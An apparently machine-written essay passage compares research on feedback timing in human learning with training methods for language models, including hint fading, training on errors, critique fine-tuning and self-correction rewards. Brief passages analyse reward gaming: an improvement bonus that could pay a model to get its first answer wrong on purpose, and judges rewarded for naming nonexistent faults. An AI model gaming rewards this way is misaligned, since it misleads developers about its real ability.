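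These results differ from the factory experiments because even a dense score leaves the correction to the learner. The policy learns from the score that one failed attempt came closer than another, but it must make further attempts to find what would come closer still, so it continues to encounter its own errors. Goodman and colleagues' account would predict problems when feedback supplies the next move. The weak results for token targets fit that prediction, but the match may be a coincidence. People explore less because they have been told what to do, while the model may have done poorly because it could not reach its targets.

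### Training on reasons or on examples

Xiang and colleagues suggest that a next step is to train policies on the judge's written comments, which could show which reasoning is missing, wrong or worth continuing. Their experiments compare scores with targets and do not test whether a model that learns the reason for a rule generalises better than one trained only on examples of the rule being followed.

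One could make that comparison by training three copies of a model on the fractions. The first would train on a thousand correctly simplified fractions. The second would train on the same fractions with an explanation that only common factors cancel. The third would need the fractions with an irrelevant comment of the same length, because extra text might change the result whatever its content. All three would probably simplify 12/24 correctly, and the second might also quote the rule.

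A more informative test would be an expression such as (x + 6)/(y + 6). The sixes are terms of a sum, so striking them out is the same mistake as in 16/64, but the expression looks nothing like the practice problems. If x is 1 and y is 2, its value is 7/8, while striking out the sixes gives 1/2. If the second copy did better on such expressions, that would be evidence that it had learned something from the reason.

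The genetics experiment is a reason not to expect this too readily. Its students read correct explanations on 20 problems and improved on problems of the same kind, but had the lowest transfer score. A model trained on explanations could likewise learn to write them after reaching an answer. To get the model to use the explanation, a developer could put it before the solution and include problems on which the familiar procedure fails, so that copying the examples gives a wrong answer.

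## Immediate feedback, delayed feedback and dependence on help

If a teacher says "no" each time a pupil simplifying fractions is about to strike out a digit, the pupil will soon complete worksheets without a mistake, but the teacher may be doing the checking for her. If the teacher waits until the end of the sheet, the pupil will make more mistakes but may also learn to catch some of them herself.

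In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter published the guidance hypothesis, a theory of this trade-off. According to the hypothesis, frequent feedback guides learners to the right response while they receive it, but they come to depend on it and don't develop the skills they need without it, such as noticing their own errors. The hypothesis therefore predicts that learners who get the most feedback will do best during practice and worst on a later test without feedback. Researchers call this switch the reversal effect.

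### A movement lasting exactly one second

*Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) reports such a reversal in an experiment with a simple arm movement. Seventy-two students practised moving a slide along a track. They had to move it 63 centimetres, bring it back to the 46-centimetre mark and then push it past a switch at the far end, all in exactly 1,000 milliseconds. Each student made 140 attempts. The experimenter plotted the time of every attempt on a graph, which one group saw after each attempt and the others after every 5, 10 or 15. All the groups got the same information about their attempts, but some waited longer for it. Ten minutes and two days after practice, the students made 30 more attempts without feedback.

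During practice, students who saw each result at once were off by 22 milliseconds on average, while those who waited for 15 results were off by 52. Ten minutes later the groups did not differ reliably. After two days the order had reversed, with an average error of about 51 milliseconds for students who had seen each result at once and 26 for those who had waited longest. (One sentence of the report attaches these last two figures to the wrong groups, but its discussion and the journal article by Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) agree that longer waits went with smaller errors.)

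These errors measure how far a student's average time was from the target. Her times varied about as much in every group, so waiting for feedback did not make the movements steadier, but it seems to have helped students keep their average close to the target. During the two-day test, those who had seen each result immediately tended to drift further from the target, while those who had waited for 15 results tended to get closer, though this difference in trend could be due to chance. Schmidt and Shapiro suggest that students who had to wait had practised judging their own movements and could tell when they were off target.

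The result is fragile because the test statistic for the two-day difference was 2.8, barely above the 2.75 or so needed for significance in an experiment of this size. Schmidt and Shapiro acknowledge that the timing is also puzzling. If the students who waited had learned more during practice, they should have done better after ten minutes too. Waiting may instead have made them forget more slowly.

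In the same project, giving feedback less often, rather than later, had no reliable effect. In this experiment, 48 students practised a faster version of the movement. One group made 102 attempts with feedback after each, another made 102 attempts with feedback after every third, and a third group made only 34 attempts, all with feedback. Two days later, the differences between the groups were well within what chance would produce. Schmidt and Shapiro called the trend encouraging and wrote in their summary that less frequent feedback leads to superior retention, but this experiment did not establish that.

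Later experiments gave the hypothesis more support. Schmidt and Bjork describe a 1990 study in which one group got feedback after every attempt. The other group got it after every attempt at first and then less and less often, a schedule called fading, and received half as much in total. Both groups did about equally well in practice, but the group with faded feedback did better afterwards, and its lead was larger after two days than after ten minutes. It did better even when the test included feedback after every attempt, as the other group's practice had, so its advantage can't have come merely from practising under conditions closer to those of the test.

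The form of help may matter too. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (1994), some people practised reaching a target with physical guidance, and others were told their results. Those guided often remembered the movement worst. When the task changed, people who had received frequent help of either kind moved least accurately.

Schmidt and Bjork list several ways in which frequent feedback might do harm. Learners may treat it as part of the task, so its removal disrupts them. It may keep them from noticing how the movement feels, which is all they will have to go by later. It may also lead them to correct every small deviation, so they never settle into a stable movement. The slide experiment gives this last idea little support. During practice, times varied by 31 milliseconds for students who saw each result immediately and by 26 for those who waited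 for 15 results, but the difference was not significant.

### Pooling the experiments

The reversal effect has not held up well in analyses that pool the experiments, although textbooks present it as a basic principle of motor learning. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer's *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning* combined 40 studies collected by 2001 and found at most a weak reversal overall. The effect appeared only in laboratory tasks, after extensive practice, and when people were adjusting one feature of a movement, such as its duration, rather than learning a new pattern. Moving a slide 140 times to hit a target time of one second meets all three conditions, but few school subjects resemble that task.

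Marschall and colleagues also had reason to doubt the 40 studies they reviewed. Only 12 reported their results completely, and none had calculated in advance how many participants it needed. They concluded that instructors need not comment on every attempt, since less frequent feedback did no measurable harm.

A later, larger analysis by McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, pooled 75 effects from 61 papers, with 2,228 people. Reducing the frequency of feedback had no significant effect during practice, shortly afterwards or on delayed tests, and its effect did not change significantly between these times. The results varied widely between studies, but no feature of the studies explained why.

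The later *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* followed a preregistered plan and requested missing data from the original experimenters. It identified 74 suitable articles but could calculate effects for only 37 studies, with 1,145 people. Less frequent feedback improved delayed performance by 0.21 standard deviations and immediate performance by 0.06. The guidance hypothesis predicts a difference between these effects in this direction, but if there were no true difference, one at least this large would arise by chance almost half the time (p = 0.47).

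An effect of 0.21 would move an average learner to the 58th percentile of the group with constant feedback, which might be a worthwhile gain. The 37 studies had about 31 people each, far too few to detect it reliably. With 15 people in each of two groups, an experiment would detect a true effect of 0.21 about 9 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent would take about 360 people per group.

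When most experiments are this small, those that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect, so journals that prefer significant results give a misleading picture. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2022) found this in research on other practice techniques that are supposed to help by motivating learners. They estimated that those studies had, on average, a 6 percent chance of detecting an effect, and concluded that selective reporting had substantially inflated the apparent benefits.

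Motor-learning researchers can't reliably reproduce their own field's finding that frequent feedback harms learning, so it is a weak reason to expect step-by-step supervision to fail. The pooled results are still consistent with a small dependence effect, or a larger one in special circumstances.

### Learning to program with a tutor

In reasoning, unlike in moving a slide, a mistake in one step can spoil all the later ones. In the 1960s, psychologists ran about a dozen experiments in which people learned word pairs and saw the right answer on only some trials. The results are hard to interpret because people usually practised until they reached a set score, so those who got less feedback also practised more, and because nobody tested them after a delay.

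Corbett and Anderson made a better comparison in 1991, using four versions of a tutor for the programming language LISP. All the students worked through the same exercises in five lessons, then took one test on paper and another in an ordinary programming environment, both without the tutor. Anderson and colleagues report the average scores.

| Version | What the program did | Test score |
|---|---|---|
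| Immediate | Responded to each error at once and required a correction | 55% |
| Flagging | Showed each error in bold and explained it on request | 55% |
| On demand | Identified the first error when the student asked | 58% |
| Whole solution only | Confirmed on request whether the solution was correct | 43% |

Students scored about the same with all three versions that gave feedback on errors, and higher than with the version that only checked whole solutions. So students who had received immediate help on every error did about as well without it as students who had received help only on request.

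The flagging version was nearly the same in practice as the immediate one, because students corrected 80 percent of flagged errors straight away. The on-demand version did test delayed feedback, because in 90 percent of exercises students did not ask for feedback until they had a complete first solution. The on-demand group scored three points higher than the immediate group, but the difference was not reliable.

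Students with immediate feedback also finished fastest. Those who could only check whole solutions took about three times as long and still failed to solve a quarter of the exercises. Anderson and colleagues conclude that test scores depend mainly on which exercises a student has solved and understood. If so, feedback on errors is useful because it helps students solve more exercises, and its timing matters little as long as they reach a solution.

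The design may even understate the value of immediate feedback, because every group did the same exercises rather than working for the same amount of time. In a course with fixed hours, students who got immediate feedback could use the time they saved to practise more.

Explanations had a similar effect in this tutor. Students who received an explanation with each error message corrected 65 percent of their errors at the first try, compared with 38 percent for students who were told only that they were wrong. But they scored 90 percent on a quiz just afterwards, compared with 91 percent for the others, and 76 percent on the final exam, compared with 80 percent. In a geometry tutor, McKendree at first also found that explanations sped up practice without a lasting benefit. After she rewrote the messages to fit each problem, students also did better at the end. Anderson and colleagues suggest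 that the LISP students solved enough problems to learn the material either way, while the geometry students had only a short time to practice, so better messages improved their results.

### Twice as many errors the next day

Three smaller experiments with LISP gave more support to the guidance hypothesis. Schooler and Anderson (1990), in *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback*, taught beginners to combine functions that take lists apart and put them together. The tutoring program responded to some students as soon as they chose a wrong function and to others only after they completed an expression. The next day, everyone solved new problems without the tutor's feedback, though they could still see what their finished expressions returned.

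In the first experiment, students with immediate feedback finished practice in about 40 percent less time and did no worse the next day. But the delayed group was at a disadvantage. When a student deleted a function, the editor also deleted everything inside it, so changing an early choice could erase correct work. Feedback also appeared as soon as students filled the last blank, which left no time for a final check. The delayed group corrected only 7 percent of their errors before the program pointed them out.

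In the second experiment, Schooler and Anderson let students replace a single function and withheld the delayed group's feedback until students pressed a key to submit. The delayed group now corrected 37 percent of its errors during practice. The next day, it averaged 22 errors, compared with the immediate group's 45, and finished the problems in two-thirds of the time.

The third experiment tested both versions of delayed feedback. The next day, students with delayed feedback made 18 errors, compared with 34 for those with immediate feedback. The delayed group also corrected 34 percent of its own errors, compared with 14 percent for the immediate group. The delay from the first experiment, which had shown no benefit there, also led to fewer errors this time. The change of editor therefore can't fully explain why the first two experiments disagreed. Each experiment had only about 30 students,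 so chance may have affected the results.

The delayed-feedback group also spent longer on the first step of each solution, a total of 425 seconds compared with 345 for the immediate-feedback group. Schooler and Anderson think the delayed-feedback students were planning more. People who expect a correction after every choice have less reason to look ahead.

A recording of one student thinking aloud shows how immediate feedback can replace a student's own plan. He had the list (q a r s) and wanted its second item. He correctly planned to take the tail of the list, (a r s), and then the head of that, a. In LISP, the function that acts last comes first in the line, so he should have typed "head" before "tail". He typed "tail" first, and the program prompted him for "head" instead. "I'm not sure why but I will go along with it," he said. By then he had lost track of the rest of his plan. He tried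 another function, and when the program prompted him for "tail", he entered it without recognising it as his own idea.

Once the line was nearly complete, the student looked back over it, saw why it worked, and later solved similar problems without error. The feedback gave him a correct example to learn from, but he could have finished the exercise without understanding it. Schooler and Anderson conclude that immediate feedback saves time and keeps students from floundering, but can push plans out of working memory and leave students with little practice at finding errors.

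These results are compatible with those of Corbett and Anderson, partly because the two studies measured different things. Corbett and Anderson reported how much of the test students got right, while Schooler and Anderson counted every error students made on the way to a solution. A student who makes many errors but repairs them all would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. This difference matters more when errors have serious consequences or are hard to notice than when a student can try again until the program works. Corbett and Anderson's lessons also covered far more material, whereas the smaller experiments tested people after one session. Later experiments used a spreadsheet tutor that let students make errors and then helped them find the cause, which tests more directly whether delayed feedback teaches students to detect errors.

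### Feedback that arrives days later

In ordinary courses, delayed feedback usually means waiting for marked homework. In *ManyClasses 1*, Fyfe, de Leeuw and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of this delay in 38 college classes with 2,081 students. Within each class, they randomly varied whether students got feedback on an assignment immediately or a few days later, then compared results on class assessments. The estimated effect of timing was 0.002, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.05.

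Unlike the small laboratory experiments, this study was precise enough to rule out a sizeable average effect. Fyfe and colleagues also tested whether any of 40 features of the classes and students changed the result, and found no clear influence. They saw hints that delayed feedback might help a little in some kinds of classes, but their sample had too few such classes to be sure.

This is consistent with Schooler and Anderson. Students in the college classes finished their assignments before anyone got feedback, so even the immediate group had to work without help. The LISP experiments compared feedback during a solution with feedback after it, and only feedback during a solution can replace the student's own decision about the next step. The guidance hypothesis gives no strong reason to expect harm from marking finished work promptly.

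### How much help, and when to withdraw it

Help can save a learner hours of fruitless searching, but it can also replace the thinking she needs to practise. Tutoring researchers call this the assistance dilemma. In the LISP results, students who could only check whole solutions wasted time and left exercises unsolved, while the man who typed "head" without knowing why had too much help at that moment.

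A natural compromise is fading, in which a tutor comments on each step while the learner is likely to get lost, then comments less as she improves. Johnson, Reisslein and Reisslein (2015), in *Transitional feedback schedules during computer-based problem-solving practice*, tried this with 156 high-school pupils who were new to electrical circuits. The pupils learned to find the total resistance of resistors connected in parallel. For resistors of 4.5, 18 and 72 ohms and a 9-volt source, for example, they would divide the voltage by each resistance to get currents of 2, 0.5 and 0.125 amperes. They would then add the currents to get 2.625 amperes and divide 9 volts by that sum to get a total resistance of about 3.4 ohms.

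Each pupil practised on four problems of this kind. One group got feedback after each of the three steps, and another got the same feedback only after all three. Two other groups switched between these schedules halfway through, one in each direction. The feedback always included an explanation and the correct solution. Afterwards the pupils solved four new problems on paper without feedback.

| Feedback during practice | First two problems (of 6) | Last two problems (of 6) | Test (of 12) |
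|---|---|---|---|
| After each step throughout | 3.71 | 4.68 | 9.49 |
| After each step, then each problem | 3.76 | 4.54 | 9.61 |
| After each problem, then each step | 2.27 | 4.08 | 8.30 |
| After each problem throughout | 2.45 | 3.63 | 7.75 |

Pupils who started with step feedback did better on the test than those who never had it. Removing it halfway made no clear difference, since the gap of 0.12 points between constant and faded step feedback was much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The order also mattered. Pupils who got feedback on whole problems first and on steps second did worse than those who got the reverse, even though both groups received the same amount of each kind.

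The practice scores exaggerate the benefit of step feedback. A pupil who miscalculated the currents saw the right values before she added them, while a pupil in the whole-problem group carried her mistake into the next two steps. The test was a fairer comparison because nobody got corrections during it. But it came straight after practice and used the same three steps with new numbers, so it provides little evidence about retention or about problems that need a different method.

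Johnson and colleagues think that step feedback helped because these pupils were beginners, and that more experienced pupils would need it less. This is plausible, but the experiment included no experienced pupils. Other evidence is consistent with this explanation but not conclusive. Marschall and colleagues found harm from frequent feedback only after extensive practice. In the scheduling experiments that Schmidt and Bjork reviewed, people who had practised very little did better practising one task at a time, while those who had practised more did better mixing tasks. If the same holds for feedback, a tutor should withdraw help according to what a learner can already do, not after a fixed number of problems.

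In a study of simulated military missions that Johnson and colleagues describe, the program moved trainees from detailed to general feedback once they reached a set level of competence. These trainees improved faster than others during training, but those who had detailed feedback throughout had caught up by the end. Another study, on monitoring aircraft, found no significant difference between several sequences of detailed and summary feedback. So far, the case for fading out detailed feedback rests more on saving the tutor's effort than on better learning.

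AI tutors worsen this dilemma because they can write out a complete solution at any point, whereas the LISP tutor supplied at most the next step and an explanation of it. If test scores depend on the exercises that students solve and understand, as Anderson and colleagues argue, a student who asks a chatbot for every solution completes the exercises without getting the benefit. Hints should do less harm if she still has to make the inference herself. Either kind of help could produce high scores on homework done with the chatbot, so a trial would have to test students after their access ends and compare them with students who had the same practice without the chatbot.

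### What delay means for a language model

The difference between immediate and delayed feedback mostly disappears when a language model is trained with reinforcement learning. The training program updates the weights only after the model finishes a solution, so a low score for step 3 can't stop the model from writing step 4, and it takes effect at the same time as the score for the final answer. Waiting a day before applying the same scores to the same weights would produce the same result.

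In reinforcement learning, a delayed reward is one that comes many steps after the choice that earned it. Scoring each step eases this problem, and would do so just as well if the scores arrived later. Waiting matters only if the model changes in the meantime, because some attempts then come from an older version and their scores may be a poor guide to what the current version should do differently.

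An update based on hundreds of attempts slightly resembles the graph that showed students 15 results at once. But the students had to remember how each movement had felt, while the training program keeps an exact record of every attempt. Withholding the scores gives the model no extra practice at judging its own work, because it isn't given the scores in either case. So the benefit that Schmidt and Shapiro attributed to waiting has no direct counterpart in model training.

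Feedback can still guide a model while it writes. Uesato and colleagues tried step-by-step selection, in which a scorer chose among candidates for each step before the model went on. Suppose a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, and a solution needs ten steps. On its own, the model completes 11 percent of solutions without an error. If it writes four candidates for each step and a perfect scorer picks a right one whenever there is one, it completes 98 percent. Without the scorer, it again completes only 11 percent, because selection has not changed its weights. The improvement lasts only as long as the help, as the guidance hypothesis describes, though the model has not become dependent in any psychological sense.

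Compiler error messages become part of the text the model reads, so a model that learns to program with a compiler can write a rough draft, read the messages and repair it. If the reward depends only on the final program, a careless first draft gets the same reward as a careful one, as long as both end up working. Training may then improve the model's repairs more than its first attempts. Repairing drafts is a sensible skill if a compiler will always be available, but relying on it is a form of dependence if the model is meant to reason soundly without one. Testing the model without a compiler would reveal this dependence.

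### Hints that disappear during training

Hints can also help a model with problems it almost never solves. A developer can put the first part of a correct solution in the prompt, let the model write the rest, and reward it for reaching the right answer. Later prompts contain less and less of the solution, until they contain only the question.

The ten-step problem from the section on step scores, in which the model gets each step right half the time, shows why this might work. If the developer supplies the first seven steps, the model has to get only three right. If training makes those three 90 percent reliable, the developer can supply only the first four steps, train until steps five to seven are also 90 percent reliable, and then remove the hint.

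| Stage | Steps supplied | Success at the start of the stage | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints at any point | 0 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| First stage with hints | 7 | 12.5% | 88% |
| Second stage | 4 | 9.1% | 78% |
| Hints removed | 0 | 3.3% | 42% |

The method works backwards from the end of the solution, so each new step the model has to write leads into a part it can already complete. The model could hardly have started without hints, but this order lets it succeed often enough at every stage to learn something.

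If the hints stayed, the model in the same example would remain dependent on them. After the first stage, it succeeds in 73 percent of attempts when given the first seven steps, but in only 0.6 percent without them, because it has had no practice at beginning the solution. Reporting only the first figure would greatly overstate what the model had learned.

The real gap would depend on how similar the steps are. If all ten use the same algebra, getting better at the last three should also improve the first seven, and the model's performance would drop less without the hint. If the hard part is choosing a method, the first line of the hint may reveal it. The model could become very good at finishing solutions but still be unable to find the idea behind them.

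Fading therefore matters more in this kind of training than it did for the pupils with the circuits. Those pupils attempted every step of every problem, with or without comments, so they had practised the whole procedure by the time the comments stopped. A model that always starts from a partial solution never practises the opening steps, much like a pupil who has only ever finished examples that the teacher began.

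A developer can find out what training with hints has taught a model by testing it on new problems without hints and comparing it with a copy that was trained for the same amount without hints. Written solutions can also help without being included in the model's prompt. In the experiments of Xiang and colleagues, only the judge read the solutions, so there was no hint to remove from the prompt.

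## Practice in finding and repairing one's own errors

Santosh Mathan and Kenneth Koedinger, who built tutoring programs for spreadsheets in the early 2000s, argued that the debate about when to give feedback may really be about what the tutor is trying to teach. A program that corrects every mistake immediately guides students towards performing like an expert, who makes none. A program could instead guide them towards performing like an "intelligent novice", who makes mistakes but notices and repairs them. It would let a wrong entry stand and respond only if the student failed to deal with it. This feedback would come some time after the mistake, but immediately after the student failed to notice it.

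### Two spreadsheet tutors

Spreadsheet formulas are good material for practice in finding and repairing errors because a wrong formula can give a right result at first. Suppose cell B1 contains an hourly wage of 10 dollars, and cells B4 and B5 contain the hours of two workers, 30 and 20. A student enters `=B4*B1` for the first worker's pay and gets 300 dollars, which is right. When she copies the formula to the row below, the spreadsheet moves both references down and multiplies B5 by B2. B2 is empty, so the second worker's pay is 0. She should have entered `=B4*B$1`, where the dollar sign keeps the reference to the wage in row 1.

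The tutor with immediate correction would stop her at the first formula and have her correct it before copying it, so she would never see the 0. The error-repair tutor would let her copy the incorrect formula. The 0 would then be her clue that something was wrong, and she could go back and add the dollar sign. If she tried to move on without doing so, the tutor would guide her through finding and correcting the error.

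In the first study, with 36 people, the error-repair tutor did not help. The group that received immediate correction and guided examples did best. Mathan blamed the repair procedure, which took nearly twenty steps even for an error as small as a missing dollar sign. The second study, with 49 people, used a two-step procedure. The error-repair group scored 74.3 percent on transfer problems, and the immediate-correction group scored 59.8 percent. Eight days later the error-repair group was still ahead, with 81.2 percent against 72.5.

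A lead of 14.5 points on transfer is large, but 49 people are too few to measure it precisely. The redesign is also a reason for caution, because Mathan explained the first tutor's failure only after seeing the results. Changing a clumsy tutor after a failed trial was sensible, but the studies had different participants as well as procedures of different lengths. A trial comparing the long and short procedures side by side would test his explanation properly.

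The second study doesn't isolate the effect of delay either. The guidance hypothesis, under which learners come to depend on frequent feedback, also predicts that students who have to wait for feedback will do better. But the error-repair tutor both delayed feedback and taught students how to trace a wrong result back to the formula. Working out why the second worker earned nothing may also have helped them better understand how references move, which would help them write correct formulas in the first place.

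### Mistakes in the training text

A language model learns mostly from finished text, from which people have usually removed their mistakes. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model would reason better if its training text included mistakes followed by corrections. In this early experiment, a program wrote school-style word problems about things like the number of backpacks in each classroom. Each sentence of a solution calculated one quantity. The typical mistake was to start on a quantity before calculating the others it depended on.

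To create the corrections, the program inserted such false starts at random. It followed each one with a marker meaning "go back", and then with either another false start or the correct sentence. At the highest rate, half the sentences had at least one false start before them. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so adding more mistakes left room for fewer problems.

The mistakes helped most on problems longer than any in training. When training problems had up to 15 operations, accuracy on problems with 23 rose from 78 percent to about 94. The trained model mostly didn't imitate the false starts. At an error rate of 0.2, a 12-sentence training solution would contain three false starts on average, but the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. Ye and colleagues explain that a correct sentence can remain the most likely one even at high error rates. If two correct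 sentences share half the probability and eight false starts share the other half, each correct sentence has a 25 percent chance and each false start about 6 percent, so a model that picks the most likely continuation will write a correct sentence.

The experiment also separates noticing an error from repairing it. Models that had seen only correct solutions still held information about their mistakes. A small added component could read from a model's internal state whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. It was 99 percent accurate overall, but caught only about 60 percent of the cases where the model had gone wrong. When the researchers made the model rewrite every sentence the component flagged, the model's accuracy rose only from 78 to 80 percent, because it had only chance to guide its next try.

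Repair was also hard to add later. When models had first been trained on correct solutions, adjusting a small number of their weights to teach them to correct mistakes helped little. Adjusting all the weights worked, but it took as much training as including the mistakes from the start. The mistakes didn't need careful design. Using a later sentence from the same solution as the false start worked nearly as well, even when that sentence would have been acceptable at that point. A gain of this size may not carry over to ordinary text, where mistakes are much more varied and nobody marks them with a signal to go back.

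### Learning to criticise solutions

A teacher can also have pupils find fault with someone else's work. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, applied this method to a language model, using 50,000 questions, about two-thirds of them in mathematics, each paired with an unreliable answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a critique of each answer. The researchers then trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to write the critiques and other copies to write solutions. They tested every copy only on solving new problems.

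| What the model learned to write | Average score on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 37.8% |
| The original answers | 35.1% |
| Original answers that GPT-4o approved | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own solutions | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1% |
| Only the shorter critiques | 55.2% |

The most useful comparison is between GPT-4o's critiques and its own solutions, because the same teacher wrote both. Critiques led by 6.7 points, and they kept most of that lead when they were about as long as the solutions. The advantage also appeared in two other models. But one of the six tests accounted for about two-fifths of the lead, and two others had so few questions that one or two answers could change the score noticeably. Critiques led to better results even though about a fifth of a sample of 50 contained inaccuracies, such as a missed error or an objection to a correct step.

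A critique may teach more than a solution because it pairs a wrong step with the reason it is wrong. Scaffolded reasoning in the genetics tutor, where students had to rule out possibilities, had a similar benefit. However, a critique of a wrong answer often supplies the right method too, so the experiment can't show whether the model gained from judging errors or from reading GPT-4o's reasoning in a different form.

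Critique training improved the model's first attempts but did not make it reliable at finding and repairing its own errors. When Wang and colleagues had it criticise and revise its own solutions, it did worse than when it answered directly. It missed real errors and marked correct work as wrong.

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports a better result for self-repair. A reasoning model trained on its own critiques solved 23.3 percent of the 2024 AIME at first and 33.3 percent after one round of correction. When trained on critiques from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 instead, it reached 40 percent after correction. The competition has only 30 problems. The first version corrected four wrong answers and spoiled one right answer, while the second corrected six and spoiled one. The results are encouraging, but the stronger critic's advantage was only two problems.

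### Rewarding a better second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, measured repair by having a model answer a mathematics problem and then telling it that there might be an error. The model got no information about whether there was one. They first tried training it to imitate examples of successful repair, with these results:

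| Training examples | Right at first | Right at second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

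Before training, asking the model for a correction did harm, because it spoiled more than three right answers for each wrong one it corrected. Training on its successful corrections made this worse. Every example began with a wrong answer, so the model learned to change answers but not when to keep them. The model in the last row had instead learned to keep its answers. Its second attempt never corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one, and measurements of the text showed that models trained by imitation often changed nothing.

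Another problem was that the examples contained mistakes the model had made before training. As training went on, the model got better at repairing those old mistakes and worse at repairing its new ones. A tutor would have the same problem if she based all her exercises on the mistakes of last year's pupils, which might be quite different from those of her current pupils.

Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on pairs of its own attempts. In the first stage, they rewarded the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's behaviour, so that training could not succeed just by improving first answers. In the second stage, they rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for improvement between them. On mathematics, the untrained model's accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points from the first attempt to the second, while the trained model's rose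 by about 4.4. Most of this 15.6-point difference came from no longer making answers worse, but the 4.4-point gain represents real repair.

A bonus for improvement can also reward a model for getting its first answer wrong. If each right answer earns 1 point and the bonus is α times the improvement, two right answers earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, which is more whenever α exceeds 1. The bonus would then work like the points for riding towards the goal in the bicycle example, which rewarded a rider for turning back and approaching again. A developer can detect this by checking whether first attempts get worse as repairs become more frequent.

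### Judging one's own proofs

With mathematical proofs there is often no final answer to check, so the reward has to come from a judgement of the reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one model to judge proofs and then used it to train another to write them. Experts had scored a set of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor faults, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. The judge wrote an analysis, then gave a score, and earned

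reward = 1 − |judge's score − expert's score|,

provided that it followed the required format.

Under this formula, a judge that correctly gives a proof 0 earns the full reward even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. The researchers therefore had experts rate the analyses and trained a second judge on these ratings to check whether the stated faults were real and justified the proof's score. They then multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. The second judge produced these ratings, so they are weaker evidence than new expert ratings would be.

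The model that wrote the proofs was a poor critic of its own work at first. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. They changed this by making the self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of its analysis.

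Accuracy is again 1 minus the distance between the two scores. If the analysis gets full marks for quality, the formula gives the following rewards.

| Judge's score for the proof | Model's own score for it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model always receives more reward for admitting a failure than for denying it, but it receives far more for a correct proof than for an honest account of a bad one. It therefore does best if it looks for faults and repairs them before submitting the proof. This is close to Mathan and Koedinger's target, because the reward depends on the final proof and on how well the model identifies its faults, and the model loses no reward for mistakes it repairs.

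The self-assessments were useful. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model's proofs improved as it reread and revised them up to seven times. When it produced 32 separate series of revisions for each problem, the judge found the proof the model rated highest to be much better than the average. In a larger search, the same model wrote 64 proofs of each problem, assessed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. They gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90.

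Selection by a scorer helped in this search too, but the model did the scoring itself, so it wouldn't need a separate scorer for a new problem. Shao and colleagues tested the system as a whole, so we can't tell from the competition results how much came from the reward for self-assessment and how much from the enormous number of attempts. Training also taught the model to agree with one particular judge, so a solution with a fault that judge overlooks can still earn full marks, as can happen with any kind of step judge.

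### Finding wrong steps without step labels

A judge model can learn to find wrong steps without labels for them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, had a model read a solution, write out its thoughts, mark each step as valid or invalid, and then predict whether the answer was right. The reward depended only on that prediction, not on the step marks. But a model that checks the steps carefully should predict the outcome better, so training can improve the checking too.

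Training raised the small model already described from 63.8 to 77.7 on ProcessBench, a test of error-finding. A version of the same size that reasons at greater length rose from 60.3 to 85.2. When the researchers instead trained the small model's original version on step labels from continuations, it scored 61.7. The small model's improvement depended on written reasoning. Training added 13.9 points when the model reasoned before giving its marks, but only 0.7 when it had to give them immediately.

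The paper gives a lower limit on how much the written thoughts must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ U − E − S.

The model's thoughts must contain at least U − E − S bits of information about which steps are valid. U is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model starts to think, E is the uncertainty corresponding to its rate of wrong predictions, and S is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if one knew which steps were valid. Suppose U is 0.9 bits and the model predicts wrongly 10 percent of the time, so E is 0.47 bits. If valid steps nearly always lead to right answers and S is 0.1 bits, the thoughts must contain at least 0.33 bits about the steps. If S is 0.5 bits, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that the thoughts contain any information about the steps.

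The experiments broadly fit this. On tasks where a model uses tools over several turns, success depends less directly on whether each step is valid, and average accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. On mathematics, a weaker model soon got better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined. It had apparently learned a shortcut: detecting that a solution was wrong without working out where the error was.

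Finding an error is also easier than explaining it. Two specialists checked 60 of the smaller model's analyses and found that it had located the first error correctly in 47, but had also explained it correctly in only 38 of those. A judge that learns only from outcomes can therefore identify the right line for the wrong reason, much as the proof judge could give the right score while reporting a fault that didn't exist.

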